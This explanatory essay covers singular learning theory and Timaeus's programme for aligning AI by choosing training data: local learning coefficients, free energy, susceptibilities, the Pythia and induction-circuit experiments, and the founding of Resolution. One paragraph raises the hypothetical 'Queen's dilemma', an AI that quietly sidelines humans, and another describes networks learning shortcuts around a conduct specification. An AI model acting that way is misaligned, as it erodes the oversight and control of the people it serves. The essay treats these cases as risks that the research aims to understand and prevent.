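# Aligning AI by Controlling How Training Data Shapes Network Structure

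## The idea and where it came from

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. The companies that build large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, mostly work on it by choosing what the models train on. In instruction tuning, they take a network that can already predict text and train it on written tasks paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training pushes the network towards the kind they preferred. Constitutional AI replaces many of those human judgments with a model's, based on a written list of principles.

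In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argued that all of these methods work by changing the effective distribution of a network's training data. The designer picks the data, and training turns it into a mechanism that no one designed directly and that, for the most part, no one has examined. Half of the paper's eight authors worked at Timaeus, a small research organisation whose members wanted to understand that process well enough to start from a desired mechanism and work out which data would produce it.

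The word "effective" matters in that claim. Instruction tuning trains on a set of documents, but in RLHF the network writes the answers itself, and human comparisons only determine which answers training reinforces. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this for reinforcement learning in general, where a model's own actions help produce the data that shapes it. The theory they build on mostly assumes independent examples from a fixed source, so this feedback loop is a real gap in it.

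### The basic concepts

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training distribution is the source of its examples, including which kinds turn up and how often. The loss measures how badly the network does on those examples. For a language model, it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69. If the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

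Training starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In the loss landscape, each possible setting of the weights has a height equal to its loss, and SGD is a noisy walk downhill.

Most language models are transformers, whose characteristic part is the attention head. At each position in a text, this block of weights selects earlier positions and carries information forward from them. A circuit is a group of parts that together do an identifiable job. The standard example is the induction circuit. When a token reappears in a text, this circuit finds the token that followed it last time and makes the same token more likely to come next.

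No engineer hands out these jobs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked the heads of a two-layer transformer through training and found them growing apart. Some became induction heads and some came to match brackets, and heads also specialised by subject matter, such as code or ordinary prose. (Two layers is tiny. Commercial models have dozens.)

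Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. Two networks can perform identically in training and still behave differently on new inputs. For example, a network trained to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested could learn to check the nesting, or it could learn to accept any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. If the training data has no strings like ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, both methods get every example right and the loss does not distinguish between them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers on a task of this kind, and different networks learned different methods.

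The remaining two concepts come from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian does not settle on one setting of the weights. She starts with a prior, φ(*w*), which spreads probability over all settings *w*, and after *n* examples she updates it to a posterior:

p(*w* | data) ∝ exp(−*n* · L(*w*)) · φ(*w*)

Here L(*w*) is the average loss on the examples. Suppose two settings start out equally probable and one has a loss lower by 0.01. After 100 examples, the one with lower loss is 2.7 times as probable as the other, and after 1,000 examples, about 22,000 times. These ratios compare single settings, but the probability of a whole region of settings also depends on its volume, so a simpler solution can be more probable than a more accurate one until there are enough examples.

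Real training produces a single set of weights, not a posterior distribution over weights. Applying Bayesian theory to real networks therefore depends on the assumption that SGD tends to end up in regions where the posterior is concentrated. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, not a theorem.

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how sensitive the predictions are to moving the weights in each direction, and positive definite means that the sensitivity is never zero. A model that fails either condition is singular. For example, suppose a model predicts *y* as *a* · *b* · *x*, with weights *a* and *b*. If the true slope is 2, then (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) all give the same function, and the best weights form a curve instead of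 a point. If the true slope is 0, the best weights form the two lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which cross at the origin, and this crossing is a singularity in the geometric sense.

Much of classical statistics assumes that models are regular, but neural networks are highly singular. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, has spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory (SLT) to handle such models. In a line about alignment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote, he warns that inspecting a singular model's weights will not tell you whether it has learnt what its designer intended, because the weights are not uniquely determined.

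### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* describes a chain from training data to generalisation. The training data and the network's architecture determine the loss landscape. The landscape and the optimiser determine the path that training takes. That path determines the network's internal structure, meaning its algorithms and representations, which in turn determines how the network generalises. In its review of 2024, Timaeus calls this the "S4 correspondence", after four kinds of structure: in the data, in the landscape, in the learning process and in the finished model.

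Parts of the chain are true almost by definition. The loss is an average over the training distribution, so changing the distribution changes the loss landscape. A trained network consists of its architecture and weights, so those must determine what it does with a new input. The substantive claim is that recognisable patterns persist through the chain, so that a researcher could match a regularity in the data to the part of the network that reflects it. Small models provide some evidence for this. Deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, learn the stronger patterns in the data earlier and more robustly. Small transformers learn pairs of adjacent words first, then longer runs, and only later induction and nested brackets.

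Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how training data shapes the mechanisms a network learns. They reason that the same training data can lead a network to learn any of several mechanisms. Mechanisms that agree on the training data, and on any tests resembling it, can disagree elsewhere, and people will use powerful systems in situations that no test covered. Good test results therefore can't assure anyone that a system is safe. Someone also has to know which mechanism the network learned and how the data produced it.

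They add two reasons to expect trouble in practice. First, other researchers had found that a little further fine-tuning easily undoes a model's safety training, which suggests that the training left only shallow structures. Second, real-world data contains deep patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. In Murfet's example, the "Queen's dilemma", a highly capable system learns that humans make comparatively bad decisions, and so comes to sideline them without ever openly contradicting them. The second reason deserves less weight than the first because it relies on a story about a system that does not exist yet, rather than an experimental finding.

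The argument establishes that behavioural tests alone can't settle the matter. It is less convincing that alignment "requires" understanding how training data shapes network structure. Someone could accept everything about underspecified data and still focus on monitoring deployed systems closely or restricting what they can do. The authors consider two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that tinkerers built steam engines, but people died as pressures rose, and making the engines safe took thermodynamics. This is an awkward precedent for a programme that puts theory first, since by their own account the accidents came before the science. The second objection is that neural networks may be too complicated to understand. They reply that interpretability research has already found rich structure inside large models, but admit that the degree of understanding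 needed for safety may be out of reach.

The paper defines alignment as making a system try to do what a human wants, and it explicitly sets aside the question of whose purposes should guide the system.

### Timaeus: from phase transitions to data

This group began with the question of how networks develop, and turned to data later. In July 2023, after a first meeting between people studying singular learning theory (SLT) and alignment researchers, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* to study networks as developmental biologists study embryos, by following how they form. They focused on phase transitions, in which the posterior of a singular model shifts suddenly from one kind of configuration to a quite different one as examples accumulate. Regular models lack these sudden shifts because their posterior narrows gradually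 around one point. The group conjectured that most of the abrupt changes people had seen during training were phase transitions, and that much of a network's structure forms in them. If so, researchers could watch for the transitions, find which weights had changed, and intervene or stop the run when something dangerous was taking shape.

They also listed ways the plan could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually. Transitions might be so frequent that no one could sort through them, or so large that each involved most of the network. Or the structures might form in separate transitions, and studying these might never lead to an understanding of the whole.

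Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. In a mid-2024 hiring notice, it listed its subjects as interpretability, generalisation outside the training distribution and the inductive biases of learning, with no separate heading for training data. Its main results that year were about measurement. With collaborators, it developed ways to estimate the local learning coefficient, singular learning theory's measure of how complex a solution is, and used these estimates to find stages in the training of small transformers, including some that the loss curve does not show. It reported also running these techniques on models with billions of parameters. At the time of the review, Timaeus had eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. It acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the techniques would work on the largest models or make any system safer.

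Vanessa Kosoy, an outside alignment researcher with her own mathematical programme, had already pointed towards the next step when she assessed the proposal by Hoogland and colleagues for the LessWrong forum's review of its 2023 posts. She called it one of the most interesting agendas in the field but doubted that phase transitions belonged at its centre. She thought generalisation mattered more, because alignment methods have to generalise correctly to work at all. She also said SLT lacked an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to SGD and of what makes neural network architectures special among singular models.

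The group's emphasis then shifted, whether or not because of her criticism. In the review of 2024 and the position paper of February 2025, the group divided its work into "reading" and "writing". Reading is interpretability, and writing is choosing data so that the right structure forms. The 2023 plan had been to catch the wrong structure as it formed. Later in 2025, members of the group argued more bluntly that alignment differs from capability work mainly in its data, because developers use the same architectures and optimisers for both. They concluded that the question is which data is right.

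The position paper also introduced the name "patterning" for writing. The term had little content until January 2026, when Wang and Murfet defined it as the problem of finding training data that produces a desired form of generalisation. They tested a solution on the bracket task and on a language model with 3 million parameters. The work was still far from being applicable to commercial systems. In its 2025 plans, Timaeus had hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months, and in spring 2026 it was still recruiting people to scale its newer interpretability methods up to such models.

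### Sequent, then Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, founded the nonprofit Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* on 15 June. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and an early contributor to RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, leads Sequent. Its founders include Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with over £15 million in July 2025. When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it gave the fund's size as £27 million.

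About two weeks after its launch, the new organisation changed its name from Sequent to Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend's formal verification startup had taken "Sequent" a month earlier. The new name refers partly to a method of proof in logic and partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting a singular shape in a form without singularities. Watanabe's theory depends on that technique.

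SLT is only one of the approaches Resolution is pursuing. The founders argue that AI companies' experimental work is unlikely to give anyone confidence that things will go well before anyone trains a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). They want to pursue several lines of theory and experiment in parallel, and they acknowledge that all of them could fail. One is scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, for instance by having two AIs debate in front of a judge. Resolution says in its launch post that SLT might provide the controls for influencing a model but not the settings to use.

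In the week of 10 July, Resolution announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder (Pirate Wires, 2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the same total and describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. The money covers Resolution's whole portfolio, of which SLT is only one part, and a small budget for grants to others.

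The portfolio now includes an agent foundations team. According to Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, its members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and they mean to continue in the spirit of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began. Researchers in that older tradition reason about ideal agents. They ask, for example, how such an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved, or when it could trust a more capable successor. Researchers in the Timaeus programme instead start with the particular network that a particular dataset produced, and test their claims by measuring trained weights and changing the data.

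Both groups work at Resolution, but they are largely betting on different approaches. Gillen writes that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else there, morally or technically. He also thinks that most technical safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be of much use if superintelligence arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to efforts to delay it.

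## Why training can prefer a simpler, wrong solution

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, as in the bracket task, machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Something other than the loss must then determine which solution a network learns. One candidate, from singular learning theory, is how much room each solution has around it in the space of weights. The theory also gives a formula for when this outweighs a difference in loss.

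### How much room a solution has

Take a network whose weights *w*\* sit at a local minimum of the loss. Consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the minimum, and let vol(ε) be the volume they fill. If ε shrinks by half, the volume shrinks too. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how fast:

λ = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ], as ε → 0

vol(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. If a model has two weights and its loss rises from the minimum as *a*² + *b*², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. In general, a regular model with *d* weights has λ = *d*/2. The earlier model, which predicts *y* as *a* · *b* · *x* with a true slope of 2, has a curve of best settings. The nearly-best settings form a strip along that curve, with width proportional to √ε. Halving ε only divides the strip's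 area by √2, so λ is ½.

Wang and Murfet interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify a setting half as far from the truth. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and singular learning theory calls a solution simple only in this sense. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this has nothing to do with having fewer parameters, and that two solutions in the same network can have very different LLCs. The LLC also depends on the training distribution, so changing the data can make a given solution simpler or more complex. For real networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained ones.

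### Trading accuracy for simplicity

The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of exp(−*n* · L(*w*)) · φ(*w*) over that region. With *n* examples, the exponential becomes negligible unless a setting's loss is within about 1/*n* of the region's best. Those settings fill a volume proportional to *n*^(−λ), so the integral is roughly exp(−*n* · L(*w*\*)) · *n*^(−λ). Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the region's free energy:

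F ≈ *n* · L(*w*\*) + λ · ln *n*

Watanabe proved this formula under technical conditions, with remaining terms that grow no faster than ln ln *n*. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm, so the more accurate region eventually becomes more probable, but this can take many examples.

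Now compare a simple, less accurate solution S with a complex, more accurate solution C. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds:

ln [ p(S) / p(C) ] ≈ (λ_C − λ_S) · ln *n* − (L_S − L_C) · *n*

Singular learning theorists call this trade-off internal model selection. Suppose the simple solution's LLC is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.001. The simple solution is then more probable until *n* / ln *n* reaches 10,000, at about *n* = 117,000.

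| Examples (*n*) | Advantage from simplicity (10 · ln *n*) | Penalty for extra loss (0.001 · *n*) | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 1 | 68.1 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 10 | 82.1 |
| 100,000 | 115.1 | 100 | 15.1 |
| 117,000 | 116.7 | 117 | −0.3 |
| 150,000 | 119.2 | 150 | −30.8 |

The preference for the simpler, less accurate solution gets stronger over the first 10,000 examples. At 110,000 examples the odds still favour it by more than 400 to 1, but by 120,000 they are about 20 to 1 against it. This abrupt switch is an example of a phase transition in the posterior.

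If the two losses are exactly equal, the switch never happens. The penalty term disappears and the odds in favour of the simpler solution keep growing with *n*, so more data of the same kind makes an unwanted simple solution more dominant. A designer would need different data that either gives the unwanted solution a higher loss or changes the LLCs.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment. They imagine a specification of good conduct, thousands of pages long, and training data that expresses it so well that the intended behaviour is the unique best fit. A network could still learn a shortcut that complies with the specification on most training inputs and has a lower LLC. With finite data, the posterior may favour this simplified version, so even a perfect specification doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. They add that compressing a model after training could make this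 worse, because compression tends to trade some accuracy for lower complexity.

This possibility is worrying, but the formula doesn't establish that shortcuts around human values have lower LLCs. The paper only argues that it is reasonable to expect such shortcuts. There's also some tension in using a large-*n* approximation to argue about what happens before *n* is large enough. In the worked example, if the leftover terms differed by 10 in favour of the simple solution, the switch would come about 11,000 examples later. For real networks, the error could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters, according to the forum comment *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Murfet thinks only experiments can settle how well the approximation works. He reported in 2023 that it had worked surprisingly well in a small model with relatively few examples, but that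 its usefulness for large language models was still an open question.

### Does gradient descent behave the same way?

All of this describes Bayesian learning, which SGD is not. The early evidence that the two are similar came from training very large numbers of networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each copy once it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often the copies produced each pattern of labels on a set of test examples. Then they estimated each pattern's posterior probability, meaning how often it would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data.

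The two sets of probabilities matched closely across several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. The match is impressive because the posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the tiny fraction of patterns that were highly probable. However, the tasks were all two-way classifications, on data such as handwritten digits and film reviews, and the method for estimating the posterior is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The optimiser and batch size also made small but measurable differences. More importantly for the alignment argument, the experiment compared the networks only at the end of training, so it can't show whether a network passes through a simple solution before reaching an accurate one.

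In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked how two-layer transformers changed during training. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), and the network had to predict each *y* from the pairs before it. Within a sequence, *y* was a linear function of *x* plus noise, with the function taken from a fixed set of *M*.

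Two methods work well on this task. One is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule, which uses only the pairs seen so far and works just as well on rules that were never in the training set. The other is to memorise the *M* rules and weight each one by how well it fits the pairs. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does worse on new rules.

When *M* was 128 or less, the networks ended up close to the memorising solution, and when it was 362 or more, close to ridge regression. Networks with *M* between 16 and 128 first moved towards ridge regression and later towards the memorising solution, so their error on new rules fell and then rose again. Internal model selection implies this order if ridge regression is simpler and slightly less accurate. Carroll and colleagues checked this by estimating LLCs. The estimate for the memorising solution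 rose with *M*, and it overtook the estimate for ridge regression at around the values of *M* where networks began to move towards ridge regression before memorising.

The match is only qualitative. For any finite *M*, memorising is at least slightly more accurate, so a Bayesian learner should always abandon ridge regression eventually, but the networks trained with large *M* never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have trained too briefly or lacked the capacity to memorise so many rules. They also suggest that SGD may follow a different principle from Bayesian inference. The two-term formula also doesn't cover grokking, in which a network memorises first and later moves to a simpler, general solution with the same loss.

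Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that their mechanism occurs in real training. It supports their account of the order of events, but the simple solution was the one that generalised to new rules, and further training replaced it with memorisation. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect simple solutions to be the misaligned ones.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) also makes some mathematical progress on why SGD might favour low-LLC solutions. It analyses gradient descent with a very small learning rate and equally strong noise in every direction, starting from weights with zero loss. The noise keeps the weights moving among zero-loss settings, and Larsson's calculations suggest that the weights drift towards the more singular settings, which mostly means those with lower LLCs. In the model *y* = *a*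 · *b* · *x* with a true slope of 0, the weights would wander along one of the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 until they reached the point where the lines cross, and then stay there.

Larsson hasn't proved that the process converges to this limit. The result also covers only solutions with equal loss, so it doesn't explain why training would arrive at a less accurate one. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. In their model, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that gives more weight to the regions SGD can easily reach. If they are right, a solution could have high posterior probability and still rarely appear in practice. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026), which extends the theory to simple policies in reinforcement learning, still described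 the link to SGD as conjectural.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had worked on the experiment with Mingard, thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference was a minor problem. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objected instead that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. A solution with a low LLC has many nearby parameter settings with almost the same loss, but it is not guaranteed to compute a function that is simple in the ordinary sense or that fits the world.

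Skalse's example was a polynomial model with 15 weights. The coefficient of *x*⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of *x*³ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), the sensible guess is that the function is always 1. Skalse argued that *x*⁴ has the lowest LLC, because it leaves the most freedom to vary the other weights, and that a Bayesian learner would therefore prefer it. He called the theory's guarantee of good generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The guarantee is relative to the assumptions built into the model, which may be bad.

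The example doesn't quite work because, as several commenters suspected, *x*⁴ doesn't have a lower LLC than the other candidate functions. By the definition of the LLC, with enough varied data, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ whether its correct value is 0 or 1. All the candidates therefore have an LLC of 5/2, and *x*⁴ has an advantage only in the much smaller ln ln *n* term. But Murfet accepted that someone could build a model with the property Skalse wanted, so Skalse's objection doesn't depend on this polynomial.

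Murfet replied that he thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalise at all. But he agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse responded that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that popular explanations of the theory had given some readers the wrong impression.

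Other replies defended more of the theory. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the expected error of a Bayesian learner approaches λ/*n* as data accumulates, which is a real result about generalisation. Skalse held that classical theory already explains success with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks do so well with relatively little. Carroll thought the polynomial was a pathological case and that low LLCs and ordinary simplicity tend to occur together in practice. Skalse believed this too, at least for neural networks, but said it was an assumption that doesn't follow from the theory.

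The alignment argument needs that extra assumption as well. A shortcut that a person could describe in one sentence may be complex for a transformer to represent, and a subtle moral distinction may be simple to represent if the network already has the right concepts. Researchers can't tell from the free-energy formula which has the lower LLC, so they have to measure it in the network they are worried about.

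## Susceptibilities: reading structure from the response to data

A solution's LLC doesn't identify which data the solution depends on. To find that out, researchers at Timaeus borrowed a measurement from physics. A physicist can apply a weak magnetic field to a material and measure how much its magnetisation changes. The change per unit of field is the material's magnetic susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a neural network, replacing the field with a small change in the training data.

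### From a change of data to a covariance

Let *q* be the training distribution and *q*′ some other source of text, such as computer code. Mixing a little of the second into the first gives

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

so *h* = 0.01 means that code replaces 1% of the training distribution. The loss on the mixture is L_h(*w*) = L(*w*) + *h* · ΔL(*w*), where ΔL(*w*) is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data.

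An observable *A*(*w*) is any number that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a particular test. Write ⟨*A*⟩_h for its average over the posterior for the mixture, which is proportional to exp(−*n*β · L_h(*w*)) · φ(*w*). This is the earlier formula with an extra factor β, called the inverse temperature, which the researcher can lower to spread the posterior out. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average changes as the new data comes in:

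χ = (1/*n*β) · d⟨*A*⟩_h / d*h*, at *h* = 0

This seems to require sampling from two posteriors, one before the shift and one after, but one is enough. Adding *h* · ΔL(*w*) to the loss multiplies the relative probability of each setting *w* by exp(−*n*β*h* · ΔL(*w*)). For small *h*, this factor is about 1 − *n*β*h* · ΔL(*w*). Multiplying by *A*(*w*) and averaging over the original posterior gives ⟨*A*⟩ − *n*β*h*⟨*A* · ΔL⟩. The probabilities now add up to 1 − *n*β*h*⟨ΔL⟩ instead of 1, so the result has to be divided by that total. Keeping only terms proportional to *h* leaves

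⟨*A*⟩_h ≈ ⟨*A*⟩ − *n*β*h* · ( ⟨*A* · ΔL⟩ − ⟨*A*⟩⟨ΔL⟩ )

The bracket is the covariance of *A* and ΔL under the original posterior. Taking the derivative and dividing by *n*β gives

χ = −Cov(*A*, ΔL)

The minus sign is there because adding data makes the weights that do well on that data more probable. If *A* tends to be high where ΔL is low, adding more of the new data raises the average of *A*.

Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers, in which the posterior consists of just four equally likely draws:

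| Draw | *A* | ΔL | *A* · ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The covariance is 5 − 2.5 · 2.5 = −1.25, so the susceptibility is +1.25 and more of this data raises the observable. With *n*β = 30, replacing 1% of the data should raise the average of *A* by 30 · 1.25 · 0.01 = 0.375, to 2.875. Exact reweighting of the four draws gives 2.866. Treating the response as proportional to the shift is called linear response, an approximation that holds only for small shifts.

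Nobody can sample the posterior over all possible weights of a real network, so Baker and colleagues use a local posterior, which replaces the prior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights *w*\*. They sample from it by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise, and any error in the samples carries over into the susceptibilities. The covariance formula lets researchers reuse the same samples for any number of datasets. To try another dataset, they only have to compute its loss at the sampled weights, with no retraining.

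### One attention head at a time

To study a single attention head, Baker and colleagues freeze all the other weights at their trained values and vary only the head's weights. Their observable is L(*w*) − L(*w*\*), the amount by which these variations raise the loss on the training distribution. Its average, multiplied by *n*β, is the usual estimate of the head's LLC. The susceptibility is therefore, up to a constant and some approximations, the rate at which the head's LLC changes when the data shifts. The free-energy argument depended on data being able to make a solution simpler or more complex, and the susceptibility measures that effect for one part of a network.

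The data shift can be as small as a single token. Let ℓ_xy(*w*) be the loss on token *y* after context *x*. The per-token susceptibility of a head is

χ_xy = −Cov(*A*, ℓ_xy − L)

The susceptibility to a whole dataset should be the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens. Baker and colleagues checked this by estimating both quantities separately. The estimates had a correlation of 0.958, and the slope of the line relating them was 9.8, compared with the 10 implied by the theory.

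Suppose the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on closing brackets. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, and the natural interpretation is that the head helps to predict closing brackets. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the changes that raise the overall loss instead make closing brackets more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and they call it "suppression". They subtract the average over all tokens before analysing the results, so a head "suppresses" a token only by comparison with the average token.

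A head's susceptibility for a token depends on the context as well as the token. In scientific papers, one head had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative ones for "to" inside a typesetting command.

### The response matrix

The per-token susceptibilities form a response matrix, with one row for each token in its context and one column for each head. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into pairs of patterns, one across the rows and one across the columns, ordered by how much of the matrix each pair explains. For example, suppose three heads have susceptibilities (−2, −2, 0) on every closing bracket and (1, 1, 0) on every ordinary word. A single pair then explains the whole matrix. Its row pattern separates brackets from words, and its column pattern groups the first two heads together. Baker and colleagues interpret the row pattern as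 a regularity in the data and the column pattern as the corresponding structure in the network. They rescale each column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before applying SVD, which makes the method a principal component analysis.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such pairs. It arranges the probabilities of each next token *y* after each context *x* as a matrix and applies SVD. The resulting patterns are the modes of the data. In the paper's toy example, a sentence that ends in a full stop can continue with either a capitalised word or a new line. One mode is the average mix of the two continuations, and the other is the contrast between them. Contexts that strongly favour one continuation have a large component along the second mode.

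They then prove that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum over pairs of modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

The number s_αβ(xy) measures how much modes α and β account for *y* following *x*, and it depends only on the data. The vector χ_αβ is the network's response to that pair of modes, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. Two tokens should therefore have similar susceptibilities if each pair of modes accounts for them to a similar degree. Different tokens will also have similar susceptibilities if the network doesn't respond to the modes that distinguish them.

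No one can compute the modes of real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every continuation of every context. Researchers can only decompose the measured matrix and hope that the result resembles the modes. At best they recover blends of the modes, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product.

### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. It had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, code and mathematics. They took 20,000 tokens from each dataset they used as a probe and analysed the two layers separately.

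| Component | Variance explained, first layer | Variance explained, second layer | Pattern in the tokens | Pattern in the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences | Induction circuit against all other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Mainly closing brackets | Includes heads known to match brackets |

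The second component is the main success. It separates five heads that earlier work on the same network had already identified (two that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token and two induction heads) from the other eleven. The induction circuit appeared in the same way in three more networks trained from different random starts. Testing against a known answer is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't show that the method would find an unknown circuit. The third component is less convincing, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

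They interpret the first component as the network having learnt to divide text into words, but part of it may come from how they estimate the covariance. The covariance formula subtracts the product of two averages, which they estimate from different sets of draws. The average of the head's observable comes from draws in which only that head varies, while the average of ℓ_xy − L comes from draws in which every weight varies, so it is the same for all heads. Tokens that become much harder to predict when the whole network is disturbed will therefore tend to have higher susceptibilities in every column, whatever the individual heads do. We can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the first component comes from this.

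Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same network through training. They put all 16 heads into one matrix, with 260,000 tokens as rows. By the end of training, the first component explained 95.19% of the variance and the second 2.62%. The second component mostly contrasted the two layers, though the heads of the induction circuit ranked highest within each layer. So the clean separation that Baker and colleagues found depends partly on treating the layers separately.

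The timing fits other measurements. The induction heads formed mainly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Over that period, the second component's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

Wang and colleagues also mapped the tokens with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep close neighbours together. On these maps, a group of space characters stuck out from the rest like a fin. Spaces with more spaces before them tended to lie further out along the fin, which suggests that the network had learnt something like counting spaces. All four networks had a fin, but it did not form the same way in each.

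This is the closest these experiments came to discovering something new. However, Wang and colleagues could not explain how the network counts, and they think the fin is prominent partly because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces. The fin also shows why it is risky to judge components by how much variance they explain, since it is invisible in the first three components and no later one explains more than about 0.3%.

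### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

A two-layer network with only attention layers is a very easy case. Gordon and colleagues moved to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. For each token, they subtracted the average across heads, which removes the response that all heads share. They then linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities and searched for groups of tokens with few links outside the group.

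The search found 510 clusters. Asterisks fell into different clusters depending on whether they marked multiplication or italics, while the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters contained months and seasons, prepositions, or the closing tags of web pages. Claude Opus 4.5 described the clusters, and people checked the descriptions. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the examples.

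The search skips the dense middle of the data by design, so it doesn't assign every token to a cluster. For instance, full stops that end ordinary English sentences have no cluster of their own, although those that end mathematical statements do.

As an outside check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and had little activity on tokens from other clusters. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

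A match rate of about half is encouraging because the two methods start from different measurements. Autoencoders use a network's activity, while susceptibilities use changes in loss when the weights vary. But the autoencoder came from the larger Pythia-70M, because none was available for Pythia-14M. An unmatched cluster could be a structure that the autoencoder missed, a real difference between the two models, or an accident of the clustering. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a token can activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster, so clusters and features could not correspond exactly.

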